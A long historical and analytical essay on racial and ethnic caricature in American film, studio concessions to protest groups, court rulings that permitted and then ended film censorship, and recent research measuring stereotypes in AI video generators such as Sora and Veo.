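The studios began changing their films before the signing. Charlie Chaplin, who was shooting *The Pilgrim*, removed grotesquely dressed Mexicans from a tavern scene and changed the ending. *The Covered Wagon* and *The Iron Horse*, two westerns of the next few years, had no Mexican characters, which was very unusual for the genre. Other producers added a title card that set the story in an imaginary country, though the country often looked a lot like Mexico.

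De los Reyes judges that the studios broadly kept their word. Mexico later banned more films, but the two sides usually settled these disputes to Mexico's satisfaction. Studios also made a habit of sending scripts to Mexico for approval, from *Viva Villa!* (1934) to films of the 1970s. The agreement did not satisfy everyone, since in 1930 a confederation of Mexican societies in Los Angeles was still asking for a committee to supervise films.

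A government that could close its market could get studios to act even on unfair complaints. De los Reyes thinks Mexico had a fair complaint about *His Majesty, the American* (1919), which argued for American intervention in troubled countries. He thinks the complaints about two of the Paramount films were unjustified, because the consuls mainly disliked seeing the poverty that the Mexican Revolution had caused. Metro made *Mademoiselle Midnight* (1924) to flatter Mexicans, and the consuls in Los Angeles and San Francisco helped with the story. The consul in Tampa still found it demeaning, and Mexico banned it.

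Spain, France, Italy, Germany and Japan contacted Hays, reportedly to seek agreements that their own people would not replace Mexicans as Hollywood's villains. Panama had supported Mexico's bans several times. But when Panama wanted the studios to withdraw *Genuine Panama*, Mexico refused to help, although its agreement with the studios covered other Latin American countries.

### A Japanese villain becomes Burmese

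Japanese Americans could not close a market to the studios. When *The Cheat* reached the Tally Theater in Los Angeles in late December 1915, *Rafu Shimpo*, a Japanese American newspaper in the city, feared that the film's rich, cruel villain would worsen the prejudice its readers already faced. The paper directed much of its anger at Sessue Hayakawa, the Japanese actor who played the villain, and called him a traitor to his country. Miyao's essay *The Cheat* (2022) quotes the apology Hayakawa published in the paper on 29 December, in which he promised to be careful not to harm Japanese communities again.

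The paper also reported that boys shouting anti-Japanese words outside the theatre had attacked a Japanese noodle-shop owner as he left. It continued its campaign after the apology, and the news reached Japan. But the film was a hit, and the producers left the villain Japanese for more than two years.

When they reissued the film in 1918, they changed him to a Burmese man by rewriting the titles between scenes. The footage still showed his room with its Japanese sliding screens and a painting of Fūjin, the Japanese god of wind. Miyao attributes the change to the wartime alliance between the United States and Japan. Robert Birchard, who wrote a book about the film's director, gave the blunter reason that there were "not enough Burmese in the country to raise a credible protest" (quoted in Tatna, 2020, *Out of the Vaults*).

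The two explanations fit together. The alliance explains the timing, because the protests were loudest when the film was new, and the producers did not act then. Birchard's remark explains the choice of Burma, which was under British rule and had no government of its own to complain to Hollywood. The villain behaved the same in both versions, so the change protected Japan's reputation without removing the "yellow peril" story. For a long time the Burmese version was the only one in circulation. In 2008 Miyao saw a restoration with the Japanese villain.

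### The Irish and MGM

Irish American organisations had been fighting the "stage Irishman", a drunken, brawling comic figure, since before films had stories. Their campaigns did not always work. In 1911 and 1912 they tried to stop a touring production of J. M. Synge's play *The Playboy of the Western World*, which they thought made Irish peasants look like savages. They used boycotts, riots and petitions, and had the actors arrested in Philadelphia, but a court soon dismissed the charges. According to the dissertation chapter *Irish-American nationalists, the Playboy controversy, and the development of American free speech*, the protests mostly gave the play publicity.

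They did better with the studios. In late 1926 they learned that a studio planned to film *McFadden's Row of Flats*, a play that had caused riots in 1903. They complained before shooting began, and the studio took the offending material out of the script.

In June 1927, MGM released *The Callahans and the Murphys*, a comedy about two families in a New York tenement. One title card explained that in Goat Alley "a courteous gentleman always takes off his hat before striking a lady". At a St Patrick's Day picnic, the two mothers get drunk on illegally strong beer and the men start a mass brawl. *Making a show of us* (McNally, 2024) points out that the story came from a book by Kathleen Norris, a proud Irish American who supported Prohibition.

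Protesters picketed cinemas and formed vigilance committees. In New York they threw light bulbs and stink bombs. *Down the rabbit hole in search of a few frames of Irish American history* (Barry, 2024) uses the studio's records to trace how MGM retreated in stages. MGM first defended the film as good-natured fun. Then it cut the references to Goat Alley, the fleas, a comic version of the sign of the cross and much of the drinking. It also added a title card praising the families' "wholesome fun and humor" and publicized the Irish ancestry of the star, Marie Dressler. Later it agreed to drop the picnic as well. After Cardinal Dennis Dougherty, the archbishop of Philadelphia, objected, the studio ordered the film out of circulation by telegram that autumn.

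The order did not end the trouble everywhere. On 25 November a Melbourne crowd of several hundred threw stones at a suburban cinema showing the film and tried to storm it, until mounted police dispersed them, according to the Greymouth Evening Star's *Picture Theatre Riot* (1927).

No complete print of the film is known to exist, though archives in Dublin and Washington hold a few minutes between them. The Irish Film Institute (2024) reports that studios afterwards consulted Irish American leaders about how to portray Irish characters, and the dissertation chapter describes the protests as the last major campaign against the stage Irishman. The protesters had also asked for national film censorship and for a New York ordinance against films that offended any race or ethnic group, but got neither.

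Some of them also attacked Jews. The *Gaelic American*, a nationalist weekly, blamed the film on Jews who "control the film industry" and accused them of demoralising a Christian country. The dissertation chapter interprets this partly as a tactic, because a supposed plot against Christianity gave non-Irish people a reason to want censorship. The Irish organisations weren't consistently antisemitic. Earlier in 1927, the magazine of the Ancient Order of Hibernians had condemned Henry Ford's attacks on Jews.

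### Black newspapers and *Gone with the Wind*

Fear of boycotts had already led studios to cut slurs, and it also influenced *Gone with the Wind*. Margaret Mitchell's novel called the Ku Klux Klan a "tragic necessity", but the film's producer, David O. Selznick, took the Klan's name out of the script early on. "I, for one, have no desire to produce any anti-Negro film," he told his screenwriter in 1937, according to *'Gone With the Wind' and Hollywood's Racial Politics*.

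Selznick was less willing to give up the worst slur for Black people, which he thought gave the dialogue flavour. In 1938 Walter White, the secretary of the NAACP, asked him to hire someone, preferably Black, to check the film's historical accuracy. Selznick replied that he intended to hire a Black adviser, but he hired two white ones. In early 1939 the *Pittsburgh Courier*, a national Black newspaper, threatened a letter campaign and, if necessary, a boycott. The *Los Angeles Sentinel* wanted readers to boycott every Selznick film, "present and future." Black members of the cast objected too, and a studio publicist promised that they would not have to say the word.

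Joseph Breen of the PCA had at first objected only to white characters using the slur. He now wanted it out completely, partly because of reports that audiences had rioted over the same word in a 1934 film. Selznick kept looking for a way to restore it, but he also wanted Breen's office to let Rhett Butler say "damn" in his last line, and he seems to have hoped that giving up the slur would help. The newspapers therefore won partly because Breen wanted to avoid trouble himself.

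The script kept the words "inferiors" and "darkies", but the *Courier*'s columnist declared victory and posed for a photograph at the studio. White lent his name to a studio form letter that described the main Black characters as "lovable, faithful, high-typed people".

White Southerners got more from Selznick without threatening a boycott. He had planned to present Black and white stars at the Atlanta premiere. When he heard that local white people would not want the Black actors there, he left them out, although he hoped for an "enormous Negro audience" for the film.

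### The meetings of 1942

White went to Hollywood in early 1942 with a letter of introduction from Eleanor Roosevelt. He argued that portraying Black people as frightened, eye-rolling and dim-witted servants did them "infinite harm", and asked for Black professional characters and more scenes that included both Black and white people. By White's account, Darryl Zanuck, the head of production at Twentieth Century-Fox, said at a meeting of producers that he had never thought about the issue before. White returned later that year. Wendell Willkie, the Republican presidential candidate of 1940, also represented the NAACP in talks with the studios, which gave the campaign more weight, according to Salem Press.

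Accounts differ on what the meetings produced. Duke University Libraries' *From Blackface to Blaxploitation* describes an agreement to rely less on stereotypes. The Conversation's *The man who began campaigning against OscarsSoWhite 74 years ago* reports only murmurs of approval and promises. Both may describe the same event, since an agreement with no penalty amounts to a promise. White could cite three 1943 war films, *Crash Dive*, *Bataan* and *Sahara*, in which Black men serve and make sacrifices. Some Black actors who made their living from servant and comic roles resented his campaign.

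Black protesters did get a caricature withdrawn in 1949, when Universal reissued a 1941 cartoon, *Scrub Me Mama with a Boogie Beat*. Civil rights groups complained about its Black stereotypes, and Universal pulled it after several months in theatres, according to Cartoon Research's *Scrub Me Mama with a Boogie Beat* (2019). The studio stood to lose only the income from reissuing an old short.

### Market power and its rivals

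| Who complained | Cost they could impose | Access | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexican government, 1922 | Loss of Mexico and perhaps other Latin American markets | Talks with the association's envoy | Written promises; decades of script consultation |
| Japanese Americans, 1915 | Little beyond bad publicity | No known talks with the producers | Actor's apology; villain Burmese from 1918 |
| Irish Americans, 1926–27 | Pickets, disrupted showings, Catholic opposition | Script changes in 1926; regular consultation after 1927 | MGM withdrew the film for good |
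| Black Americans, 1937–42 | Boycotts | Letters and lunches | One slur removed; a few better roles |

Mexico is the best test of whether market power mattered, because it made much the same complaint twice. In 1917 it was a minor customer and got very little, but by 1922 it was a major one and got a signed agreement. Market size probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because Obregón also used a harsher method. He banned all of a company's films over a single one and had customs officers to enforce the ban.

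Market size explains even less about how studios treated Black audiences. Selznick expected them to buy many tickets, and the white South was a relatively small market. But giving Black characters more dignity risked losing white Southerners. Studios could drop drunken Irishwomen and Mexican bandits without upsetting other customers, because no part of the American audience insisted on seeing them. White Southerners also had people inside the industry, while Walter White usually had to ask for a meeting. *Screening the Troubled South* names several of these insiders, including the Paramount executive Y. Frank Freeman and Lamar Trotti, who had pressed for changes to *Laughter in Hell* when it was still a synopsis.

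Wartime policy explains the new titles on *The Cheat* and much of what White achieved in 1942 and 1943, when the government wanted films that would raise Black morale. *'Walter's Thing'* (Cripps, 2005), a study of the NAACP's later attempt to set up a Hollywood bureau, concludes that the organisation had only sporadic success until its goals matched the Allies' war aims. But Mexico and the Irish succeeded in peacetime. Mexico had stayed neutral in the First World War, and the film censorship that Wilson promised its journalists mostly affected films about the fighting.

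Changing taste is a weaker explanation. *The Cheat* was popular, and *The Callahans and the Murphys* opened to encouraging reviews. A general fatigue with stock types would not easily explain why the Irish drunk and the Mexican bandit became riskier for studios in the 1920s while the Black servant lasted through the 1930s.

Individual producers made a difference within these limits. Selznick removed the Klan before any boycott threat, and Zanuck's studio released *Crash Dive*. But Selznick also kept his Black actors away from Atlanta.

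Studios found it much easier to remove a character than to write a better one. Westerns made after the Mexican agreement avoided offence by leaving Mexicans out. After the Second World War, according to The Conversation, Hollywood responded to criticism of its Black stereotypes by leaving out Black characters, and Black actors may have had fewer roles than before White's campaign. A company running a video model could likewise stop complaints by refusing to depict a group at all.

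## How did the courts permit and then end film censorship?

In February 1915 the US Supreme Court ruled that states could censor films, and it did not reverse that ruling until May 1952. By then Hollywood had begun to make films that criticised racism, and southern censors were banning them. Distributors sued over the bans, but the case in which the Court reversed its ruling was about religion. The Court never decided whether a censor could ban a film for its treatment of race.

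### Why the Court allowed it

The Mutual Film Corporation argued that Ohio's censorship law burdened trade between states, violated free speech and gave censors lawmaking power without a standard to follow. The free-speech argument relied on Ohio's constitution. In 1915 the Supreme Court did not yet apply the First Amendment to the states, and Mutual had dropped its federal free-speech claim.

In *Mutual Film Corporation v. Industrial Commission of Ohio* (1915), Justice Joseph McKenna, writing for a unanimous U.S. Supreme Court, rejected all three arguments against Ohio's film censorship law. He conceded that films might be "mediums of thought", but said the theatre and the circus were too, and officials already licensed those. Showing films was a business run for profit, so he did not think Ohio's constitution protected it as it protected the press. He also thought films were especially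 capable of evil because they were so attractive and men, women and children watched them together.

Mutual's lawyers had warned that words like "moral" and "harmless" would lead to "unjust discrimination against some propagandist film". McKenna answered that such terms "get precision from the sense and experience of men". For films about race, this answer mattered more than the Court's point that film exhibition was a business, because it let each board decide for itself what counted as harmful.

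The ruling slowly lost its legal support. In 1925 the Court began to hold states to the First Amendment's protection of speech. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931) it struck down a law used to shut a scandal-mongering newspaper. It called the law a prior restraint, meaning a government bar on expression before it reaches the public. In 1948, in the antitrust case that separated the studios from their theatres, Justice William O. Douglas wrote that the Court had "no doubt" that films were part of the press. The remark was not binding, since the case was not about censorship, but film companies' lawyers thought it invited a new challenge.

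### Memphis and Atlanta in court

*Motion Picture Censorship* (Kupferman and O'Brien, 1951) reprints the letter in which Lloyd Binford, the Memphis censor, rejected the children's comedy *Curley*. Binford wrote that "the south does not permit negroes in white schools" or recognise social equality between the races, "even in children". All six states with active censorship boards, including Virginia, had passed the film without cuts.

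The producer of *Curley* and its distributor, United Artists, sued. The Tennessee Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of their case in 1949, mainly because they had not registered to do business in the state, but said in passing that censors had no authority to use race or colour as the "sole legal basis" for banning a film. Binford told reporters, "We'll just have to pass these pictures." But he added that he would still ban *Lost Boundaries* because its hero, a Black man passing as white, was "an imposter and a liar", a reason that did not mention race. Within weeks he was complaining that a revival of *Imitation of Life* showed the worst case of racial equality he had ever seen, though he eventually passed it with changes. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the *Curley* case in 1950.

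In Atlanta, the censor could ban any film that in her opinion would "adversely affect the peace, health, morals and good order" of the city. Christine Smith banned *Lost Boundaries* under this clause. The city admitted in court that the film was not obscene, lewd, licentious or profane, and argued only that it would stir up strife between white and Black people. According to Kupferman and O'Brien, the film had already played in Birmingham, Alabama, and Jackson, Mississippi, and *Pinky* had played in Atlanta with no noticeable effect on public order.

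In *RD-DR Corp. v. Smith*, the trial judge, Chief Judge Andrews (1950), criticized the ordinance, writing that the censor had no standard beyond her personal opinion and that the ban attempted "a degree of thought control". He dismissed the suit anyway because the 1915 ruling still bound him.

The *Lost Boundaries* appeal went to the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covered Georgia. In *Rd-dr Corporation et al. v. Smith et al* (1950), Chief Judge Joseph Hutcheson defended the 1915 ruling as correct. He refused to "consult crystal ball gazers" about what the Supreme Court might do next, but predicted that the justices would "fully reaffirm it". They overruled it less than two years later. In October 1950, however, they declined to hear the *Lost Boundaries* case, with only Douglas on record as wanting to. Kupferman and O'Brien repeat a trade press rumour that the justices did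 not want another discrimination case just then, and used doubts about the producer's legal status as an excuse.

Northern censors also banned anti-racist films on the grounds that they would cause disorder. In 1950 Chicago's police censors refused a permit for *No Way Out*, in which a Black doctor faces white hatred and a race riot breaks out. They wrote that it would "create unrest among the colored people". The NAACP, which had campaigned for bans on *The Birth of a Nation*, protested against this ban. The mayor appointed a committee, and the censors passed the film after the distributor cut a scene of people arming for the riot.

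### *The Miracle* and *Pinky*

In November 1950, New York licensed *The Miracle*, a short Italian film by Roberto Rossellini about a poor woman who believes that the stranger who fathered her child was Saint Joseph. While the film played in New York City, the Regents, who ran the state's education department, received hundreds of letters and telegrams for and against it. They watched it and had the licence withdrawn because they found it "sacrilegious", which was a ground for refusing a licence under state law. The distributor, Joseph Burstyn, sued.

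In *Joseph Burstyn, Inc. v. Wilson* (1952), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protected films. Justice Tom Clark wrote that films communicated ideas even when they were meant to entertain, and that being sold for profit did not cost them protection any more than it did books and newspapers. If films did have a greater capacity for evil, he wrote, that might justify some kinds of control, but not "substantially unbridled censorship".

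Clark then considered New York's requirement that Burstyn get a licence before showing the film. This was a prior restraint rather than a punishment afterwards, and a state needed an exceptional reason to impose one. New York's highest court had interpreted "sacrilegious" to mean that no film could treat a religion with "contempt, mockery, scorn and ridicule". Clark thought a censor applying this standard would end up following "the most vocal and powerful orthodoxies" and suppressing views that a religious minority held sacred. He concluded that protecting religions from views they found distasteful gave the state no legitimate interest strong enough to justify banning a film in advance.

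The decision was narrow. A state could not ban a film because a censor found it sacrilegious, but Clark left open whether a clearly written law could let censors stop obscene films. The censorship boards therefore kept operating.

A week later, the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Gelling v. Texas* (1952). W. L. Gelling, a theatre manager in Marshall, Texas, had been fined by the city for showing *Pinky* after a hastily formed local board banned it. The ordinance let the board refuse any film that it thought "prejudicial to the best interests of the people of said City". The Court reversed the conviction in a single line that cited the *Miracle* ruling and an earlier case on vague laws. Justice Felix Frankfurter added that the ordinance was too indefinite to satisfy due process. Neither he nor the Court named the film or mentioned race, and the same ruling would have protected someone who showed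 *The Birth of a Nation*.

### "Harmful" in Ohio

Ohio's censors could still refuse any film they did not consider "harmless". In November 1951 they refused *Native Son*, the film of Richard Wright's novel about a young Black man in Chicago who kills a white woman. The Supreme Court of Ohio's *Superior Films, Inc. v. Department of Ed., Division of Film Censorship* (1953) reproduces their reasons. The censors found the film harmful because it "contributes to racial misunderstanding", because it risked "undermining confidence that justice can be carried out", and because it showed racial friction when everyone should be united against subversion.

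The board that had once banned *The Birth of a Nation* for stirring up hatred of Black people used similar language against *Native Son*, a film by a Black writer about what racism did to a Black man. Its second reason, that the film would undermine confidence in the courts, would apply to any honest film about racist courts. The censors considered *Native Son* three times, after the distributor made cuts, and then refused to look at it again.

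The Ohio court upheld the censorship law in April 1953 and found its wording "sufficiently clear, definite and comprehensive". The case that went on to the U.S. Supreme Court concerned *M*, a thriller about a child murderer, rather than *Native Son*. Ohio had rejected *M* as "harmful" without further explanation. In *Superior Films, Inc. v. Department of Education of Ohio* (1954), the justices reversed the Ohio judgment with one sentence and a reference to the *Miracle* case.

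Ohio's judges then had to work out what the sentence meant. In the Supreme Court of Ohio's *R.K.O. Radio Pictures v. Department of Ed., Division of Film Censorship* (1954), five of them concluded that the law was unconstitutional, but they needed six votes to formally declare it so. They instead ruled that every order the censors made under the law was "unreasonable" and "unlawful". This removed the ground for refusing *Native Son*, and the state's long ban on *The Birth of a Nation* ended the same year.

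Television had already weakened the censors' control. The Motion Picture Association of America's *Superior Films, Inc. v. Dept. of Educ. of the State of Ohio* (1953), a brief that Hollywood's trade association filed in the *M* case, reported that 1,836 films were shown on Ohio television between 1948 and 1952. These included 484 that the censors had cut for theatres but that aired uncut, and five that the censors had banned.

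### The Freedman safeguards

After 1954 the remaining boards relied mostly on obscenity, the ground Clark had left open. A distributor tried to get the boards abolished by refusing to submit a film in Chicago, but in *Times Film Corp. v. City of Chicago* (1961) the Court ruled five to four that requiring films to be submitted in advance was not always unconstitutional.

Ronald Freedman, a Baltimore theatre owner, then challenged the way the boards worked. In 1962 he showed *Revenge at Daybreak* without submitting it to Maryland's censors. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Freedman v. Maryland* describes it as an unobjectionable French film about the Irish uprising of 1916. He chose it because it was unobjectionable, and the state conceded that it would have granted a licence, so he was convicted only for refusing to submit the film.

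In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), Justice William Brennan wrote that a state could require distributors to submit films in advance only if its procedure met these conditions:

1. The censor must carry the burden of proving that the film is expression the Constitution does not protect.
2. The censor must, "within a specified brief period, either issue a license or go to court" to stop the showing. A statute or an authoritative court ruling must guarantee this.
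3. Before a court has finally decided the matter, any restraint may only preserve the status quo, and only for the "shortest fixed period compatible with sound judicial resolution".
4. The procedure must assure a prompt final decision by a court.

Maryland met none of these requirements. Its board had no deadline, and an exhibitor whose film was rejected had to sue and persuade a judge while the film stayed off the screen. In the one reported case that showed how long this took, the first ruling came after four months and the final one after six. Brennan also noted that Maryland's highest court had overruled the board in every reported case, which suggests that the censors were often wrong and that many rejected films were not worth a lawsuit. A distributor could show the film in the rest of the country instead, as the companies that filmed Jack Johnson's 1910 victory had decided to do.

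Brennan's conditions shifted the burden of delay from the exhibitor to the government. In 1968 the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a Chicago procedure that allowed 50 to 57 days before the city had to go to court. Virginia closed its censorship board in 1966, while Maryland rewrote its procedure and kept its board.

Douglas and Justice Hugo Black agreed with the result but thought that no form of film censorship was constitutional, however quickly the censors decided. The conditions left a gap because they dealt with how a censor decided and put few limits on what he could object to. Maryland's law, for example, counted a film as an incitement to crime if it made "contempt for law" look respectable. Read literally, that covered a sympathetic film about a sit-in at a segregated lunch counter. Under the new rules, the board would have had to defend such a ban promptly before a judge.

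### Punishing the insult afterwards

A state could also wait until a racist film was shown and then prosecute the people responsible, as it might for libel. Ordinary libel law protects people whose reputations have been damaged by false statements. It is little help when a film slanders a whole race, because no individual can show that the film was about him. Group defamation laws dealt with this by making it a crime to insult the group.

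In 1917 Illinois passed a law on publications and exhibitions that listed moving pictures and plays by name. The law made it a crime to show one that portrayed "depravity, criminality, unchastity, or lack of virtue" in citizens of any race, colour, creed or religion and that either exposed them to contempt or was likely to cause a riot.

The date and wording of the Illinois law make a connection with *The Birth of a Nation* likely but not certain. The film had played in Chicago two years earlier and closely matched the law's description. Kupferman and O'Brien credit the film with a number of ordinances against the derision of minorities, though they mean city ordinances, not state laws. Illinois had another motive, since white mobs were attacking Black residents of East St Louis that summer.

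Even if prosecutors had enforced the law energetically, it would have caught only some racial caricature. It could have applied to a comedy about melon thieves, which portrayed criminality, but probably not to Mammy in *Gone with the Wind*, who is honest, chaste and devoted.

The law reached the Supreme Court in a case about a leaflet. Joseph Beauharnais ran the White Circle League, a segregationist group in Chicago. In January 1950 his volunteers handed out a leaflet that urged the city to keep Black people out of white neighbourhoods and accused them of rape, robbery and drug use. The trial judge told the jury to convict Beauharnais if it found that he had published the leaflet. The jury convicted him, and he was fined $200.

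The Court upheld the conviction in *Beauharnais v. Illinois* by five votes to four in April 1952, four weeks before the *Miracle* ruling. Frankfurter wrote that a state could clearly punish someone for falsely calling one man a rapist or a robber, and that Illinois, given its history of race riots, could reasonably punish the same accusation against a group. He treated libel as outside the First Amendment, so Illinois did not have to prove that the leaflet was about to cause violence. Clark voted with him. The Court thus let states punish racial libel after publication, then stopped them from banning films in advance as sacrilegious.

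The dissenters worried about who would use such laws next. Black quoted an old saying to warn any minority groups that welcomed the decision: "Another such victory and I am undone." Douglas predicted that a Black person would one day stand trial "for denouncing lynch law in heated terms". Three years earlier, Elmer Rice had made the same argument about film bans to the mayor of Syracuse.

Events partly proved them right. A city official in Alabama sued the *New York Times* over an advertisement supporting Martin Luther King, and a jury awarded him $500,000. The suit concerned his own reputation, not group defamation, but it showed how libel law could be used in the South against speech supporting civil rights. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the Court threw out the award and ruled that libel laws had to satisfy the First Amendment, which removed the main support for Frankfurter's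 reasoning.

Other rulings further limited the government's power to restrict speech. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Court overturned the conviction of a Klan leader and held that a state could punish advocacy of lawbreaking only when the speaker intended to incite imminent lawless action and was likely to succeed. In 1978 a federal appeals court struck down ordinances that Skokie, a Chicago suburb, had passed to stop a Nazi march, and doubted that the *Beauharnais* decision was still good law. *R.A.V. v. City of St. Paul* (1992) held that even where a government may ban a type of speech, such as face-to-face insults likely to start a fight, it may not ban only the racist examples.

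Illinois had dropped its law in 1961, but similar laws survived elsewhere. Cincinnati was still convicting people in the mid-1960s under an ordinance against pamphlets "subjecting to ridicule or contempt" any group because of its race or religion, as the Ohio Court of Appeals' *City of Cincinnati v. Black* (1966) records. The Supreme Court has never formally overruled *Beauharnais*, but a conviction like Beauharnais's would be very unlikely to survive today.

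### Why the caricatures stayed

The rulings of 1952 to 1965 freed *Pinky* and *Native Son* from the censors, but they could have little effect on the stock types, which the censors had mostly left alone. They also made a law against racial caricature harder to write. Connecticut once came close to such a law with a film tax that let an official revoke the registration of any film that offended racial or religious sensibilities. A federal court upheld the tax law in 1925, and the state repealed it two years later.

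Such a law would almost certainly have failed after the *Miracle* case. New York's courts had described their sacrilege rule as a bar on "a visual caricature of religious beliefs", and Clark had found it far too broad. A ban on visual caricatures of a race would have given censors much the same discretion. After 1965, censors would also have had to prove that the First Amendment did not protect the film they wanted to ban, and a film did not lose that protection by showing a servant in a demeaning role.

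None of this affected Hollywood's own rules, because the First Amendment restricts governments and the trade association was a private body. In its 1953 brief, the Motion Picture Association of America attacked state censorship as unconstitutional and described its Production Code as "a workable alternative to official restraint". Its members had distributed 304 of the 463 features released in the United States the year before. The Code still banned depictions of interracial relationships. A producer who lost a scene to a state censor could now go to court and cite the *Miracle* ruling, but he had no constitutional claim against the association if its reviewers asked him to take the same scene out of the script.

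## How do video models produce racial caricature?

Researchers have used controlled tests to measure default stereotypes, which video models add without being asked. Most of the evidence on caricature that users request comes from news reports about widely shared clips, so it is a poor guide to how often people make such clips.

### How to score a video for bias

*VEAT Quantifies Implicit Associations in Text-to-Video Generator Sora* (Sun, Saxon and colleagues, January 2026) tested whether the first version of OpenAI's Sora made videos of Black people that had more in common with unpleasant scenes than its videos of white people did.

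The researchers typed every prompt into Sora by hand and collected 3,660 five-second clips in sets of 30. One set showed faces on a grey background, generated from ten typically European American names such as Adam and Emily. A matching set used ten typically African American names such as Jamel and Malika. For comparison, they also made videos of pleasant words, such as "freedom" and "friend", and unpleasant ones, such as "filth" and "murder".

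They then scored the videos in four steps:

1. They took a still frame every quarter of a second, which gave 20 frames per video.
2. They ran each frame through CLIP, a model that turns a picture into a vector (a long list of numbers). Pictures with similar content get vectors that point in similar directions.
3. They averaged the 20 vectors, so that each video had one.
4. They compared videos by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

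Each face video gets a score, *s*:

*s = average similarity to the pleasant videos − average similarity to the unpleasant videos*

The difference between two groups of faces is then:

*d = (average s of group 1 − average s of group 2) ÷ standard deviation of s across both groups*

Here is an example with invented numbers and only two videos in each group:

| Face video | Similarity to pleasant | Similarity to unpleasant | *s* |
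|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| Emily | 0.22 | 0.23 | −0.01 |
| Jamel | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| Malika | 0.19 | 0.26 | −0.07 |

The first two videos average 0.03 and the last two −0.03, a gap of 0.06. The standard deviation of the four scores is 0.05, so *d* is 1.2. Researchers usually call a *d* above 0.8 large, but the groups still overlap, since Jamel's video scores higher than Emily's. With groups of equal size, this version of *d* cannot go above 2, because the standard deviation in the formula grows with the gap.

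### Sora's results

For the real names, *d* was 1.04, meaning that the European American names produced videos closer to the pleasant ones. When prompts stated race directly, *d* was 1.13. The same method gave 1.54 for flowers against insects, a pair the researchers included because almost everyone finds flowers more pleasant.

The racial gap was mostly among men. White men scored far above Black men (*d* = 1.41). Black women scored slightly above white women, but that difference could be due to chance.

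These figures depend on CLIP, which learned from captioned pictures on the web. Earlier research had found human-like social biases in models of this kind. If CLIP places Black men's faces closer to pictures of murder and filth, part of the gap comes from CLIP, not Sora. The team checked its scores against people's ratings of ten kinds of scene, such as beaches and wars, and the two matched well, but the check did not include faces. Readers also can't tell from a low score what was unpleasant about a picture, and a plain face on a grey background is not necessarily a caricature.

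The researchers also measured whether videos of 17 occupations and seven academic awards were closer to videos of white or of Black people. For five jobs that people associate with white workers, such as lawyer and scientist, the average *d* was 0.93 towards white. For five associated with Black workers, such as janitor and bus driver, it was 0.27, still towards white. That is less surprising given that about 60 per cent of American janitors are white and 18 per cent are Black. Across all the jobs, the scores towards white rose with the percentage of white workers (correlation 0.83).

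Then the team added a sentence to the job prompts: "Please ensure that your output is unbiased and does not rely on stereotypes." Scores for jobs such as lawyer moved close to zero. But the videos of janitors and postal workers, which had leaned slightly towards white people, now leaned towards Black people. The added sentence shifted every job in the same direction, regardless of where it started, so asking Sora to avoid stereotypes made it more likely to show a Black janitor.

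Services that rewrite users' prompts can add a sentence like this themselves. WIRED's *OpenAI’s Sora Is Plagued by Sexist, Racist, and Ableist Biases* (2025) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson who said that the company researches how to adjust prompts and training data to reduce bias. The Sora result suggests that applying the same correction to every prompt will reduce some stereotypes and add others.

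### Couples, dancers and truck drivers

WIRED tested Sora with 25 prompts, generating ten videos for each. For "An interracial relationship", seven of the ten videos showed a Black couple and one showed a white couple. For "A white person running", four showed a Black runner in white clothes. These look like language errors. In the second case, the model seems to have applied "white" to the clothes instead of the person. Such errors still matter to users who want to avoid a stereotype but can't get the model to follow the prompt.

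The reporters found a weaker link between skin tone and job than one might expect. Half of the men in the "political leader" videos had darker skin, though most of the professors and pilots had lighter skin. With neutral prompts, nearly everyone looked clearly Black or clearly white, so a test like this can reveal little about how Sora portrays Mexican, Asian or Native American people, whom silent films also reduced to stock types.

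One newer test did include a Native American subject. In The Markup's *How we tested and evaluated AI-generated dance videos* (2026), reporters asked four models (Sora 2, Veo 3.1, Kling 2.5 and Hailuo 2.3) for nine dances, including the Macarena, a Mexican folklórico dance and the bird dance of the Cahuilla Band of Indians in Southern California. All but one of the 36 videos showed somebody dancing, but none showed the requested dance.

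Emily Clarke, a Cahuilla dancer, reviewed the bird dance videos for The Markup's *Generative AI is eating culture* (2026). She said the songs and movements were "completely off" and the regalia was similar only in having skirts with ribbons. That one similarity came from the user's prompt, which had asked for a ribbon skirt.

The Markup measured accuracy rather than stereotyping, and the models did no better with the chicken dance. But the mistakes do different harm, because most viewers would spot a bad Macarena, while few people outside the Cahuilla could tell that a lifelike woman in a ribbon skirt was performing an invented dance. Silent westerns also showed audiences an invented version of Native American life that most of them could not check.

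*Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation* (Park, Min et al., 2026) tested Sora 2 Pro and Veo 3.1 with 24 videos covering age, disability and class, but not race. The prompts described two people and left open which one would, for example, fail at a task. When the two were a truck driver and an optometrist, the videos often made the driver the incompetent one, and Veo added canned laughter after the driver failed. In the disability case, however, the nurse relied on others more often than the blind person did, which reversed the stereotype.

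The same researchers did include race and nationality in a larger test of still images. Across all their categories, the share of biased pictures was 18 percentage points higher in four-panel comics than in single photos. A comic has to show why things happen and who is to blame, and so does a video with a plot and dialogue. Sora's faces on grey backgrounds had no story, so their scores could miss much of how a model portrays race in a scene.

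### Clips that people asked for

Google released Veo 3 on 20 May 2025. Within six weeks, *Racist AI-generated videos are the newest slop*, by the nonprofit media monitor Media Matters, documented racist clips on TikTok that appeared to come from Veo 3. Media Matters identified the clips by the "Veo" mark in the corner, by hashtags and usernames, and by errors such as gibberish text. None of the clips or their segments ran longer than eight seconds, Veo's limit. Many of the clips were openly anti-Black and used monkeys to represent Black people. *Racist videos made with AI are going viral on TikTok* (Roth, 2025) reported that one of the videos had 14.2 million views.

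Using animals in this way lets people make racial caricatures without mentioning race, because the prompt can ask for a monkey. The method is still in use. *AnimalFarm* (November 2026), a study of hateful AI images in which animal characters stand for human groups, gives examples from TikTok with between 820,000 and 3.9 million views.

The best-known case is a set of fake videos of angry food-stamp recipients that spread in late October 2025, when a US government shutdown threatened payments from SNAP, the federal food-stamp programme. Many showed Black women and drew on the older stereotype of the Black "welfare mother". WSB-TV's *‘Digital blackface’* describes one in which a Black woman in a bonnet screams about losing her benefits, and another in which a woman uses her benefits card to buy fast food.

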